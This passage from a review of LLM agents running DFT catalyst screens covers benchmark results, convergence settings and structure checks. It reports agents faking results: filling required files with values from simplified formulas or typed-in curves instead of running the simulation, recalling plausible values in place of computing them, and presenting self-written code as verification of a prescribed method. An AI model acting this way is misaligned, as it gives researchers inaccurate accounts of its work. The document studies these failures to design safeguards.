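All nine models ran in MatClaw, a harness in which the model acts by writing Python code. The tenth agent was GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which passed 86 single tasks, compared with 85 in MatClaw. Gemini 4 Carbon came last because it left 34 tasks unfinished after an hour. With two and a half hours for those tasks, it passed 86 in total.

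The stronger models lost little when the developers only lengthened the task or only shortened the prompt, but they lost more when the developers did both. A catalyst screen is also a long task that users often start with a short prompt, so the last column is probably the closest to real use.

The developers sorted the failures of three models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) by cause. A scientific error is a wrong physical choice, or a right one coded incorrectly, for example with a wrong sign. An operational error is an input file that the software can't read, or an answer in the wrong format. In the single tasks, 90 runs failed, with 42 scientific errors and 44 operational ones. In the workflows, 38 of the 50 failed runs had scientific errors and none had operational ones. Nearly all of the other 12 ran out of time.

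Errors in using the software disappeared in the workflows because the agent ran the programs. When a program rejected an input file, the agent saw the error message and could fix the file. In the single tasks, all 18 such failures occurred where the agent wrote input files without running them. Scientific errors produce no such message, and they account for all six workflow failures of the two strongest models in the table with workflow results, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

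The workflow on chromium nitride, a magnetic compound, shows how an agent can miss an anomaly. After a DFT calculation, the agent uses the program Wannier90 to convert the electron states, which extend through the whole crystal, into functions concentrated around particular atoms. The agent then uses these functions to calculate exchange constants, which measure how strongly the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms influence each other. Wannier90 also prints the functions' spread, a measure of how far they extend. In runs that passed, the spread was 25 to 28 square ångströms.

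Fifteen runs of this workflow failed, nine of them with unsuitable settings for the Wannier90 step. In these nine, either the spread reached 105 to 215 square ångströms, four to eight times the normal value, or one stage of the calculation did not converge. Wannier90 printed the anomaly every time, but the agent went on to calculate the exchange constants without correcting the settings. The constants were off by up to 116 percent, enough to more than double a value or reverse its sign.

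The figure of nine out of fifteen counts only failed runs, so it isn't the rate at which agents miss anomalies. In other runs, an agent may have seen a large spread, changed the settings and passed. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon passed this workflow every time with full guidance, but they may have chosen good settings at the start rather than corrected bad ones after seeing an anomaly. The result shows that the problem exists, but is weaker evidence of how common it is in the newest models.

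### Runs that finish with wrong physics

Better models fail in ways that are harder to notice. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 molecular dynamics problems, running each model in three general-purpose harnesses. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenHands harness, solved 69 percent of the easy problems, 30 percent of the medium ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. The problems were sound. Five graduate students in the field simulated ten systems each, and all 95 of their values agreed with the reference values.

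Weaker models mostly failed early, through syntax errors or by giving up. Stronger models got further and then reported wrong values. Runs that finished without an error message made up 22 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's failures and 38 percent of GPT-5.5's, but only 6 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 1 percent of Qwen 3.8 27B's. The stronger models' having fewer failures of other kinds does not fully explain this difference, because Opus 4.8 failed on more than half of the problems. These errors therefore affected more than a tenth of all its runs, compared with at most 6 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

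Most of the wrong values came from simulations that the agent had set up incorrectly, and the rest came from incorrect analysis of correct simulations. Even when Kumar and colleagues supplied correct simulation output for 50 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got the right answer on only 72 percent.

These figures are an upper limit on how often the agents missed a visible anomaly in such runs, because sometimes nothing in the output looks odd. Simulation software can accept an unsuitable model of the forces, or a run too short to reach equilibrium, without reporting an error. A similar pattern appears in astrophysics. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested an agent system called CMBAgent on eighteen tasks. The system's main failure on simple calculations was code that ran but gave wrong values, and on longer analyses it often produced physically inconsistent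 results without diagnosing them.

Fabricated answers were rarer in MDGYM, where they made up no more than 6 percent of any model's failures. In those runs the agent either recalled a plausible value from its training or estimated one with a short Python script instead of the simulation.

### What agents do with an odd result

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents respond once something has gone wrong. Its 30 tasks come from physics papers in 11 subfields. For each task, the agent reads the paper, writes the simulation code from scratch and tries to reproduce the published data. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34 percent overall. It scored 92 percent for supplying everything the task asked for, but 21 percent for the accuracy of its data. No agent fully reproduced any of the papers.

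Qiu and colleagues report that the agents almost never worked backward from wrong or missing output to its cause. In one electrodynamics task, the scripts ran to completion but produced no data. In another task, a missing factor of *i* (the square root of −1) turned a whole table of results into "not a number". A physicist would test such code on a case with a known solution or check intermediate values against known limits, but the agents rarely did either and usually accepted the output.

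Qiu and colleagues describe several tasks in which the agent wrote reasonable code, ran into errors or slow convergence, and then filled the required files with values from a simplified formula or a fitted curve instead of results from the intended calculation. In one case, the plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and drew exponential curves with decay constants that the agent had typed in. The instructions prohibited this. Qiu and colleagues think that agents gradually lose track of such instructions during long runs.

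PRBench is harder than a catalyst screen because the agent has to write the simulation program itself instead of using an established one. The models tested on it are also several generations old, and Qiu and colleagues describe these behaviours without counting how often they occur.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields, including one in which the agent builds a catalyst surface and places an adsorbate on it. For a sample of runs, they labelled each step of the agent's written reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. In 68 percent of these runs, the agent obtained a result and continued without using it. In 26 percent, it revised a belief because a test had contradicted it.

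Some agents even stated the contradiction. In one run, an agent identifying a molecule from its spectra proposed an isopropyl ester. The ester's predicted spectrum has a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent noted the mismatch but still submitted the ester as its final answer. In another run, a molecular dynamics simulation failed because the agent had confused a directory with a file. The agent blamed the heating rate and did not revise any of its six hypotheses across three errors.

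The 68 percent figure makes agents look worse than they are. The share was 82 percent for tasks that follow a set procedure, such as building surfaces, yet the best agents scored almost perfectly on the simpler versions of those tasks. Much of the tool output in a routine procedure only confirms that a step worked, so an agent can ignore it without harm. Ignoring output does damage when it contains a warning. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) are also old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current ones.

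### Possible explanations

CompMat-Bench suggests that the necessary knowledge may be missing from the models' training data. Researchers learn what a normal Wannier90 log looks like by running the program many times, and they rarely write it down. Mistakes shared by different models are some evidence for this. One task asks for the input files of a two-layer material with six types of atom. A line in the file has to name an element for each type, but the example in the manual has only two types and gives no general rule. All four agents examined in detail wrote only two names, as did all 15 repeat runs. The same four agents also left out the correction for the weak attraction between layers in a related DFT task. Models from three companies made these mistakes, so checking with a second model may not expose them.

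But missing knowledge can't explain every case. It doesn't take years of practice to see that an empty output file is a problem, and the agent that proposed the ester had already written down what was wrong with it. In MDGYM, the models answered 80 to 90 percent of multiple-choice questions about the same simulations correctly, far above their success rate at running them. These results show that a model can know a rule and still not apply it, though the questions don't test whether it can recognize a bad log.

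Pressure to finish may also contribute, though lack of time is probably not the main reason. In CompMat-Bench's workflows, successful runs took a median of 25 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33 minutes for Gemini 3.8 Flash, out of five hours allowed, so both agents would usually have had time to repeat a calculation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was much slower and often hit the limit. When Kumar and colleagues raised the time budget on 50 problems from 300 to 600 seconds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by only 4 percent.

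The demand for a complete answer seems more important. In MDGYM, a missing answer file scores zero, so an agent loses nothing by submitting a doubtful number. The results from PRBench fit this explanation, since its agents scored high on completion but low on accuracy, and filled required files with values they had not computed. A screening prompt that asks for an energy for every material creates the same incentive. Allowing the agent to return "unresolved" with a reason would at least remove the need to give a number for every material, although none of these experiments tested that change.

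An agent may also never have read the relevant output. In long campaigns, agents can leave the results of whole jobs unread. MatClaw returns to the model only what its Python code prints, so if the code runs Wannier90 and passes its files straight to the next program, the spread may appear only in a log that the model never reads. According to the published account of the nine runs, the anomaly was in the output, but the account does not establish that the agent had read it. The remedy depends on whether it had. If the agent had not read the value, the harness needs to show it. If the agent had read the value without recognizing it as abnormal, it needs to know the normal range.

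Agents may also miss anomalies that a person would see in a picture. Kumar and colleagues viewed every reference simulation in a graphics program to confirm that the atoms moved realistically, but their agents worked from the command line and returned a file of numbers. A person looking at a relaxed slab will usually notice at once that the molecule has left the surface, whereas an agent that works only with text has to choose to measure the molecule's distance from it. Giving agents images may help less than hoped, because models misread them. Qiu and colleagues grade tables of numbers instead of plots for this reason, citing misread axis scales among the errors. Unseen plots also can't explain why agents carried on in the nine runs, where the warning was text.

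Finally, the agent may have had nothing to compare the value with. An agent working on chromium nitride could not see that successful runs had a spread of 25 to 28 square ångströms, and a spread of 150 does not look wrong by itself. Agents do raise concerns when a reference is available, and those in Huang's reproduction study often did so without being asked.

This explanation is the most directly useful for a screen, but the evidence for it is indirect because Huang's agents used a different model on different tasks. Having a reference value is also not enough by itself. The agents in PRBench had the published paper and still accepted bad output, and the agent with the ester had a measured spectrum to compare with. Huang's procedure also required a numerical comparison for every claim, which made any mismatch easy to see.

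No single explanation covers all of these cases, but the agents often repaired a run when a program rejected their input and often continued when the only sign of trouble was an anomalous number in the output. Kumar and colleagues point out that in ordinary programming, failed tests and error messages show an agent what to fix, while there is no comparable check of whether a simulation is physically right. An agent used to programming work may therefore treat a finished run as a correct one.

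Switching to another general-purpose harness does little about this. In MDGYM, which compared harnesses of this kind, the choice of model explained 16 percent of the variation in scores and the choice of harness 0.1 percent. Ríos-García and colleagues also compared general-purpose harnesses and found that the choice mattered little. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better in the engineered harness of Liu and colleagues than in their bare one. The engineered harness's notes on the physics may have contributed to the improvement along with its checks, but the result suggests that a harness can help if it contains knowledge of the subject.

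### What changes when the materials are unknown

A screen of unknown materials has no published values to prompt an agent to question its results. A strange value that would count as a failure to match in a reproduction may look like a discovery in a screen, because the agent is searching for unusual materials.

A target energy range gives the agent no reason to look at a material's structure. If an OH group breaks apart during relaxation and the energy of the fragments happens to fall in the range, the agent records a hit unless something checks the structure. If the energy falls far outside the range, the agent drops the material. Dropping materials this way can also hide a problem with the whole screen. One extreme adsorption energy may be a real result, but ten could mean that a reference energy is wrong.

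The user therefore has to supply the expectations that a published paper would otherwise provide. They can include a few well-studied materials in the screen without telling the agent their known values, then compare the results with those values. They can also check the results against known relations, such as the nearly constant difference between the energies of OOH and OH. For intermediate quantities like the Wannier90 spread, a few good runs on similar materials can establish a normal range.

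The code should check each value against its range, since an agent can notice a contradiction and carry on. If a value falls outside the range, the harness can stop the workflow and return an error with the value and the limit. The agent then receives the bad number as a failed step to fix, which is the form it handles best. The agent may adjust settings until the error goes away, much as agents in some AutoMat runs adjusted them to match a published number, so the harness should also log every change the agent makes after a failed check.

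Limits that are too strict would remove the materials a screen is meant to find, such as a surface that really breaks the relation between OOH and OH. If an anomaly remains after a repeat calculation with sound settings, the harness should keep the candidate out of the ranking until a person has looked at it.

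## Choosing settings and repairing failed calculations

An agent running a screen chooses numerical settings at the start and changes some of them later when a calculation fails. A bad initial choice usually affects every material, but a later change may apply to only some of the calculations whose energies are subtracted to get an adsorption energy, and then their common errors no longer cancel.

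### Functional, pseudopotentials, spin and corrections

The user chooses the functional first, because each pseudopotential file is made for a particular functional. PBE is a common default for solids, and RPBE, a variant of PBE, usually gives better adsorption energies. Every calculation in the screen has to use the same functional.

*DefectSkills* (Yuan, Zhu and Hautier, 2026) provides written instructions for agents that calculate defects in crystals with VASP, a widely used commercial DFT program. Its rule for pseudopotentials, which a catalyst screen also needs, is that the agent must use the same file for an element in every calculation, including those on the pure elements, and record each file's name and release.

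The user then has to decide how to treat spin. An electron's spin points up or down, and a calculation without spin polarization forces equal numbers of both. This saves computing time but gives the wrong energy for anything magnetic. An oxygen molecule, for example, has two unpaired electrons, and without spin polarization its energy comes out roughly 1 eV too high. Many oxides of iron, cobalt and nickel also need spin polarization. The agent has to give their atoms starting magnetic moments. Different starting values can lead the self-consistent loop to different magnetic states, so the agent should also record the final moments.

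The last settings to choose are corrections for effects that the functional describes badly, usually a +U term for strongly interacting electrons, as in cobalt oxides, and a dispersion term for weak attraction between layers. Agents in CompMat-Bench left out the dispersion term. A slab with molecules on only one side creates an artificial electric field across the empty space above it, so it may also need a dipole correction.

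In *VASP Agent*, Xia, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose such corrections for each material. It added a +U term for oxides containing titanium and a dispersion term for layered tellurides, and the researchers argue that these choices were better than their standard reference settings. That may be right for each material on its own, but a correction applied to only some materials can shift their positions in a ranking relative to the others. It is safer to set a rule before the screen starts, such as using one +U value for cobalt in every oxide.

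More computing time cannot settle any of these choices, so a specialist should make them or at least approve them.

### Convergence tests

By contrast, a test can show when the cutoff and the k-point mesh are fine enough. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that runs such tests itself. The system first calculates a reference energy with a very high cutoff of 120 rydbergs (about 1,630 eV) and a dense mesh. It then tries lower cutoffs with the mesh fixed, followed by coarser meshes with the cutoff fixed. It selects settings that keep the energy within 1 meV per atom of the reference.

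A tolerance of 1 meV per atom allows an error of 0.024 eV in the total energy of the 24-atom system that DREAMS used for carbon monoxide on platinum. That is about a quarter of the energy difference of interest, which was about 0.1 eV. Most of the error cancels in the subtraction, but the test on total energies does not show how much remains.

Testing the adsorption energy itself is more informative. DREAMS does this for the settings that define the slab, such as its thickness. When it varied the number of atomic layers held in place during relaxation, the adsorption energies agreed to within 0.002 eV. Ranking does not require this much precision, because Chatterjee and colleagues estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.3 eV for a single hydrogen adsorption energy.

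Fully testing every material in a screen would take a lot of computing time. A reasonable compromise is to test a few that are likely to be demanding, including one that contains the element whose pseudopotential needs the highest cutoff, and to use the strictest settings found for every material. For the mesh, the user should fix the spacing between points instead of their number, because a larger cell needs fewer points for the same precision.

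### Why the settings must then stay fixed

This example uses invented but realistic numbers. A slab contains 36 metal atoms, and raising the cutoff from 400 to 500 eV lowers its energy by 0.01 eV per atom.

| Cutoff | Slab with CO | Bare slab | CO molecule | Adsorption energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 eV for all three | −216.30 | −200.00 | −14.80 | −1.50 |
| 500 eV for all three | −216.71 | −200.36 | −14.84 | −1.51 |
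| 500 eV for the slab with CO, 400 eV for the others | −216.71 | −200.00 | −14.80 | −1.91 |

Changing the cutoff from 400 to 500 eV shifts the adsorption energy by only 0.01 eV if all three calculations use the same cutoff. Mixing the two cutoffs makes the molecule appear to bind 0.4 eV more strongly. Nearly all of that difference arises because the computed energy of the 36 metal atoms changes with the cutoff, which is unrelated to the molecule. Yet all three calculations converged, and the resulting −1.91 eV is a believable value.

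An agent can easily produce the case in the third row. A slab with an adsorbate may fail to converge even though the bare slab converges, as happened in one of the DREAMS tests. If the agent repairs the failed job by raising its cutoff but doesn't raise the bare slab's cutoff to match, the binding will look too strong. If it does this repeatedly, the materials that were hardest to compute will move in the same direction in the ranking.

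The cutoffs can also differ without anyone changing them. In *AutoDFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn their system's language model that VASP takes the cutoff from the pseudopotential files if the input does not state one. VASP then uses the highest value among the elements present. The standard files give about 230 eV for platinum and 400 eV for carbon and oxygen, so a bare platinum slab would run at a lower cutoff than the same slab with CO on it.

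Once the tests are done, the settings should go in one file that code uses to write every input. In DREAMS, similarly, the language model specifies one complete input, and code copies it for the other calculations in a test, changing only the parameter under study. If a setting that affects the energy has to change later, the agent must repeat every calculation used in an energy difference with the changed one. When the screen ranks candidates, this in practice means repeating all of its calculations.

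### A worked case: DREAMS

DREAMS divides the work among several agents. A supervisor writes the plan and revises it as results arrive. The DFT agent builds structures, tests convergence, writes input files and analyses the output, while another agent submits jobs to the computing cluster and monitors them. If a job does not converge, the DFT agent calls a convergence agent, a language model that reads the job's files and suggests changes. The agents share a store of data called the canvas, so they don't have to copy numbers from one conversation to another.

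The first benchmark tested DREAMS on the lattice constants of 27 elements. DREAMS built the right crystal structure for all 27, and its lattice constants differed from a human expert's DFT values by an average of 0.36 to 1.00 percent, depending on the crystal type. In the study's first version, the prompt gave the agent the experimental lattice constant as a starting point, which made the task easier.

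The second benchmark is closer to a catalyst screen. On the platinum surface Pt(111), a CO molecule can sit on top of a single atom or in a hollow between three atoms, and the agent has to calculate the difference in adsorption energy between the two sites. The "111" gives the direction of the cut through the crystal.

In the first version, the supervisor added a calculation for the free CO molecule that was missing from the plan before submission. Seven of the eight production jobs then failed. The convergence agent suggested changes, the DFT agent rewrote the inputs, and after two rounds of repair all eight jobs converged. According to the University of Michigan's *DREAMS* project page, the system applied every changed setting to all related calculations.

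This first version gave a difference of 0.104 eV in favour of the hollow. The revised version, with a newer model and added checks, gave 0.1078 eV, and the human expert got 0.108 eV. During the revision, an automated check found that no test had justified the provisional cutoff of 80 rydbergs. A wider test gave 95, and because this change came late, the agent had to repeat the calculations that depended on the old value.

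Wang and colleagues also gave two other agent frameworks the same DFT tools and the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. ChemGraph's answers were off by 389 percent on average, or about 0.42 eV, because it repeated calculations and overwrote intermediate files. MDCrow never finished. All the systems had the same 0.55 percent error on a short task, calculating the lattice constant of lithium, so that task alone would not have revealed the difference. The comparison isn't entirely even, since MDCrow's developers built it for molecular dynamics and Wang and colleagues adapted its prompts themselves.

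The close match with the expert is weaker evidence than it looks. Without the added checks, DREAMS came within 0.2 percent of the expert's value, but only 81 percent of the essential steps succeeded. The calculations for testing slab thickness and vacuum spacing had not converged, and the agent picked values that seemed reasonable instead. Wang and colleagues attribute the close match partly to errors that cancelled out. With every check active, all 26 essential steps succeeded and the error was 0.1 percent, but the agent used about 13 times as much input text.

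The University of Michigan page still lists a success rate of 100 percent for the version without the checks. The old and new percentages are consistent with Wang and colleagues having first counted 21 steps and later added five, all of which DREAMS got wrong. The success rate depends on which steps the evaluators count, and the early count apparently left out the tests that are easiest to neglect.

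### Why CO on platinum is a puzzle

The expert's value itself conflicts with experiment. At low coverage, experiments find CO on top of single platinum atoms, whereas PBE and most functionals of its kind predict that it sits in the hollow. *The CO/Pt(111) Puzzle*, a 2001 paper by Peter Feibelman and colleagues, drew attention to the conflict and gave it its name.

The usual explanation is that common functionals place CO's empty orbitals too low in energy. Some electrons flow from the metal into these orbitals when CO bonds, so the functionals exaggerate this flow and the bonding that comes with it. The exaggeration is greatest at the hollow site, because CO touches three platinum atoms there instead of one.

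A result from Wang and colleagues fits this explanation. In their calculations, CO took up 0.15 to 0.18 more electrons in the hollow than on top with all three functionals they tried. They present this extra transfer as the reason CO binds more strongly in the hollow. It helps explain why the functionals predict stronger binding there, but real CO binds more strongly on top.

They also had DREAMS estimate the uncertainty due to the functional, using 2,000 variations of the BEEF-vdW functional. The average difference was 0.12 eV in favour of the hollow, with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV, so zero, where the two sites would be equal in energy, was more than ten standard deviations away. The standard deviation measures only how much related functionals disagree with each other, and they can all share the same error. Taken at face value, the estimate all but rules out the site that CO occupies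 in experiments. Wang and colleagues conclude that functionals of this type are unlikely to match experiment fully, and suggest more advanced ones and corrections for temperature and coverage.

VASP Agent did the same calculation and also favoured the hollow site, by 0.165 eV. Published DFT values range from 0.10 to 0.24 eV, so both agents' results are within the range, even though VASP Agent's is more than 50% larger than DREAMS's. DREAMS matched one expert's calculation to a fraction of a percent, but competent calculations of the same quantity vary far more than that.

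Comparing the agent's result with an expert's DFT value tests whether the agent can carry out the method, but not whether the method suits the materials. To check that, someone preparing a screen needs a few materials with measured adsorption energies or known binding sites.

### Which repairs are harmless

A self-consistent loop often fails because it overcorrects. In each round, the program mixes some of the new electron density into the old one. If it mixes in too much, electrons can slosh back and forth across the slab from round to round without settling. Mixing in less damps this motion, and a higher limit on the number of rounds gives a slow calculation time to finish. Both changes affect how the loop reaches its solution but normally not the final energy.

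In a metal, tiny changes in energy can switch an electron state between full and empty, which makes the loop unstable. Smearing avoids this by letting states near the boundary be partly full, over an energy range set by the smearing width. A larger width helps convergence but also changes the energy. Wang and colleagues pointed to DREAMS's larger smearing width (0.02 instead of 0.01 rydbergs) and looser tolerance for the loop as reasons why it deviated slightly from the expert.

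The table gives common repairs with the names under which they appear in input files.

| Change | Quantum ESPRESSO | VASP | Effect on the final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rounds | electron_maxstep | NELM | None |
| Gentler mixing | mixing_beta | AMIX | Normally none |
| Different solver | diagonalization | ALGO | Normally none |
| Looser tolerance | conv_thr | EDIFF | Small, but adds noise |
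| Wider smearing | degauss | SIGMA | Changes it |
| Different cutoff | ecutwfc | ENCUT | Changes it |
| Different k-point mesh | K_POINTS | KPOINTS | Changes it |
| Spin polarization off | nspin | ISPIN | Changes it for anything magnetic |

For magnetic materials, the self-consistent loop can have several solutions, and changing the solver or mixing may lead to a different one. After repairing a calculation this way, the agent should compare the magnetic moments with those of related calculations.

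In the first version of DREAMS, the convergence agent's suggestions included both types of repair. It proposed raising the limit from 200 to 300 rounds, cutting the mixing factor from 0.7 to 0.3 and using a mixing scheme suited to uneven systems, all of which are harmless for platinum. But it also proposed a smearing width of 0.03 rydbergs and a cutoff of 80 rydbergs. The agent gave a sensible reason for each suggestion, and an expert might make any of them for a single calculation. But when one result is subtracted from another, the new smearing width and cutoff are safe only if every related calculation uses them too.

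In the revised version, when some slabs with CO failed to converge, the DFT agent changed only the mixing and the solver, which affect how a calculation converges. It rejected changes to the smearing and the mesh, which would have affected the computed energy. It left the bare slabs alone because they had already converged with the original solver settings. An automated check warned that the two sets of slabs now had different solver settings. The supervisor overruled the warning because the cutoff, mesh, smearing, tolerance and pseudopotentials were identical, which is sound reasoning for a non-magnetic metal.

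### Finding changed settings in the logs

The program's output records the settings actually used, so it is a better source than the agent's summary of a repair, which may be incomplete, or the input file, which does not show defaults. Yuan and colleagues have the agent compare each input with the prescribed settings before submission, and read the settings back from the finished output before any analysis. In a screen, a short script can extract the functional, pseudopotential names, cutoff, mesh, smearing and spin treatment from the outputs behind each adsorption energy, and reject the result if any differ between outputs. The script must allow the free molecule a different mesh, because one point is enough for a molecule alone in a large box, and a different spin treatment if only the molecule is magnetic.

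The output also shows why a job failed, which helps in judging the repair. More rounds are a reasonable remedy if the energy was still falling steadily when the program reached its limit, while gentler mixing makes more sense if the energy was swinging up and down. If neither works, the structure itself may be at fault. For example, two atoms may be too close together, in which case no solver setting will give a meaningful energy.

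When it is unclear whether a repair affects the energy, the agent can repeat one successful calculation with the repaired settings. If the two energies agree within the tolerance of the screen, the repair was harmless for that material. Such comparisons require the harness to keep the files of failed attempts. AutoDFT moves them to a separate folder whose name includes the attempt number and the type of failure.

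### Agents that depart from the instructions

An agent can fail to follow detailed instructions. Yuan and colleagues tested their instructions on barium cadmium phosphide, a semiconductor, using OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort. The same model passed all 24 fully guided workflow runs in CompMat-Bench. The agent completed the study, and its results broadly agreed with the group's earlier calculations, but the researchers had to intervene because of three major errors.

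In one case, a relaxation became numerically unstable, and the agent restarted it from the last saved structure. Unreliable forces had produced that structure, so the new run could have converged to the wrong arrangement of atoms. The researchers had the agent return to the original structure and switch to a more robust solver. In another case, the agent created a folder in the wrong place and tried to set up a calculation inside it.

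In the last and most troubling error, the agent wrote its own code to calculate how many defects form at a given temperature, although the instructions required a particular open-source package. It then presented a second calculation, also done with custom code, as verification of the prescribed method. Two programs written by the same agent may well share a mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the result is correct. In a catalyst screen, an agent could similarly replace a group's tested script for adsorption energies with its own version.

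One demonstration is too few to tell how often such errors occur. Yuan and colleagues used the errors to refine the instructions, which now have strict rules for restarts. If a relaxation merely ran out of time, the agent may continue from the last structure after checking that it is intact. It may start again from scratch only if energies or forces are no longer finite numbers, the solver has failed, or the saved structure is unreadable. It must then use the original structure and may change only the solver setting. For other types of calculation, if the new solver also fails, the agent must report this and wait for a person.

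### Fixed workflows and free-form agents

A fixed workflow, which gives an agent little freedom, keeps settings consistent almost by default but stops at problems its designers did not foresee. AutoDFT and VASP Agent both show that a more flexible system finishes more calculations.

Yang and colleagues tested AutoDFT on 34 tasks from the VASP documentation. Fixed templates without a language model completed 23. A version in which GPT-5.2 wrote a plan at the start and fixed rules carried it out completed 28. The full system completed 32. It chooses the settings for each step only after seeing the results of earlier ones, monitors running jobs, repairs failures and reviews each finished step.

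In further tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a plan with all settings fixed in advance succeeded on 76.5 percent of tasks, averaged over three runs. Letting the model repair failed jobs raised this to 81.4 percent, and the full system reached 91.2 percent. Without the review of finished steps, the full system fell to 82.4 percent in a single run. These tests suggest that having a model examine converged results helps at least as much as letting it repair calculations that did not converge, although the differences amount to only a few tasks each out of 34.

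In these tests, success means that the calculation converged and passed the benchmark's validation checks, but the results could still be inaccurate. On 20 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results, AutoDFT's formation energies deviated from the database values by 0.29 to 0.41 eV per atom on average, depending on the language model. Researchers use formation energy, the energy of a compound relative to its pure elements, to judge whether a material is stable. Yuan and colleagues, for example, treat phases within 0.05 eV per atom of stability as serious competitors, so errors this large make the formation energies useless for judging stability. Yang and colleagues do not identify the cause. Mismatched settings or reference energies are one possibility, because a formation energy, like an adsorption energy, is a difference between separate calculations.

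Xia and colleagues compared VASP Agent with a fixed workflow in which a language model only suggested the VASP settings. The agent completed all 40 relaxations of crystals with defects, while the workflow completed 31 to 36, depending on the model. For band gaps, the agent completed all 24 tasks and the workflow completed 21 to 24. When an input was malformed or a file was missing, the agent could try to fix the problem, whereas the workflow stopped.

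But the agent's energies also deviated more from those calculated with the reference settings, by a median of 5.65 meV per atom, compared with 2.20 for the workflow using the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Xia and colleagues trace several of the largest deviations to corrections the agent chose for particular materials, so a deviation is not necessarily an error. It would become one if energies calculated with different settings were subtracted from each other. On a slab of 36 atoms, 5.65 meV per atom adds up to 0.2 eV. VASP Agent guards against this by using the same pseudopotentials, cutoff, mesh and smearing for all the energies in a subtraction, but the corrections can still vary between the materials being ranked.

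A catalyst screen repeats the same few calculations on many materials, so an agent running one needs less freedom than it would for the varied tasks in these benchmarks. Fixed code can write the inputs and subtract the energies, while the agent diagnoses failures and chooses from a short list of harmless repairs. Anything that changes the energy would need a person's approval and a rerun of all related calculations.

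The harness also has to stop the agent when it has no repairs left to try. With GPT-5.2, only 31 of the 71 AutoDFT cases that needed recovery converged. By default, AutoDFT restarts a failed job from its last structure, the practice that Yuan and colleagues had to correct. It also limits how often the reviewing model can revise the plan, and at that limit it accepts the current step even if the model's review calls for another revision. In a screen, that rule would let a doubtful energy into the ranking. The harness should instead mark the material as unresolved and keep the files from every attempt.

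## Checking the relaxed structures

A calculation can use consistent settings and converge normally but still give the energy of an anomalous configuration instead of the intended structure. Such configurations are common. In *AdsorbML*, Lan, Palizhati and colleagues (2022) discarded 19,432 (23 percent) of the results from 85,658 DFT relaxations covering 973 combinations of surface and adsorbate.

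Some molecules break apart on some surfaces, so a correct relaxation can also produce an anomalous configuration. But the subtraction then no longer gives the adsorption energy of the intended molecule.

### How each anomaly changes the energy

| What happened | Effect on the computed adsorption energy |
|---|---|
| The adsorbate detached | Near zero if the reference is the free molecule itself |
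| The adsorbate broke apart | Often too low, so binding looks too strong |
| The adsorbate moved to another site | Right for the new site, wrong for the planned one |
| The adsorbate sank into the slab | Describes an atom inside the material instead of on it |
| The surface rebuilt itself | Includes the energy change of the surface, often too low |
| The starting geometry was wrong | Can be anything, because the calculation describes a different system |

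A screen keeps the lowest energy over all placements, so anomalies that lower the energy cause the most serious errors. Suppose an OH group stays intact in 29 of 30 placements and breaks apart in the other. If the fragments have the lowest energy, that value replaces the correct result. Detached molecules usually have a high energy, so the screen discards them. They affect the result when the molecule detaches from every starting position, or when the screen is meant to find weak binding.

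The adsorption energy formula subtracts the energy of the bare slab in its original form. If the adsorbate makes the surface rearrange in a way that lowers the slab's own energy, the formula wrongly counts that decrease as binding.

### Checking the starting structure

Comparing a structure before and after relaxation cannot reveal a mistake that was there from the start. If a slab is missing layers, for example, relaxation does not add them. The risk of such mistakes is greater when a language model writes the code that builds the structure. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MASTER, that addresses this risk with a form that experts wrote in advance.

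The user asks in plain English for, for example, a CO molecule on a single silver atom on a copper surface. One agent has Codex write a script that builds the structure, then makes images of it from three directions. Another agent fills in the form using the images and the structure file. A reviewing agent accepts the structure or sends it back with written comments, for up to five rounds.

The form has eight yes-or-no questions, each with room for an explanation. They cover whether the structure meets the user's request, whether the numbers of atoms and layers are right, whether the correct layers are fixed in place, and whether the adsorbate has the right position, orientation and height. Two questions are identical, apparently by mistake. The reviewer may accept a structure only if every answer is yes.

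Rothfarb and colleagues had the system build 18 structures ten times each, and experts judged the results. The system got 97.2 percent right in the end, but only 47.8 percent on the first attempt. In a run with an osmium atom, the first structure had two copper layers instead of six. The second had the CO molecule upside down, with its oxygen facing the metal. The third was correct. CO normally bonds through its carbon, so the upside-down structure could have given a much weaker binding energy with nothing in the log to indicate a problem.

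At the same error rate, a screen of 1,000 structures would still contain about 28 wrong ones. Ordinary code can answer most of the form's questions more reliably, because counting layers or checking whether carbon is lower than oxygen takes a few lines. The form is most useful for deciding whether the structure is what the user meant. It covers only starting structures, so the relaxed ones need a separate test.

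### The neighbor-graph test

A neighbor graph lists which atoms are bonded to which, based on the distances between them. Two atoms count as bonded if they are closer than a cutoff, usually the sum of their covalent radii times some factor. Lan and colleagues used the following test for AdsorbML and for OC20-Dense, the Open Catalyst dataset they built with it.

1. Take the starting slab with its adsorbate, the relaxed slab with its adsorbate, and the relaxed bare slab. Because the simulated cell repeats, measure each distance to the nearest copy of the other atom.
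2. List the bonds within the adsorbate before and after relaxation, using a factor of 1. If the lists differ, label the structure "dissociated".
3. Look for bonds between the adsorbate and the surface after relaxation, using a factor of 1.5. If there are none, label it "desorbed".
4. Compare the bonds among the surface atoms with and without the adsorbate. Each bond found in one structure with a factor of 1 must also exist in the other with a factor of 1.5. Check this in both directions, to catch bonds that broke and bonds that formed. If any bond fails, label it "surface changed".
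5. If the structure has no label, pass its energy on.

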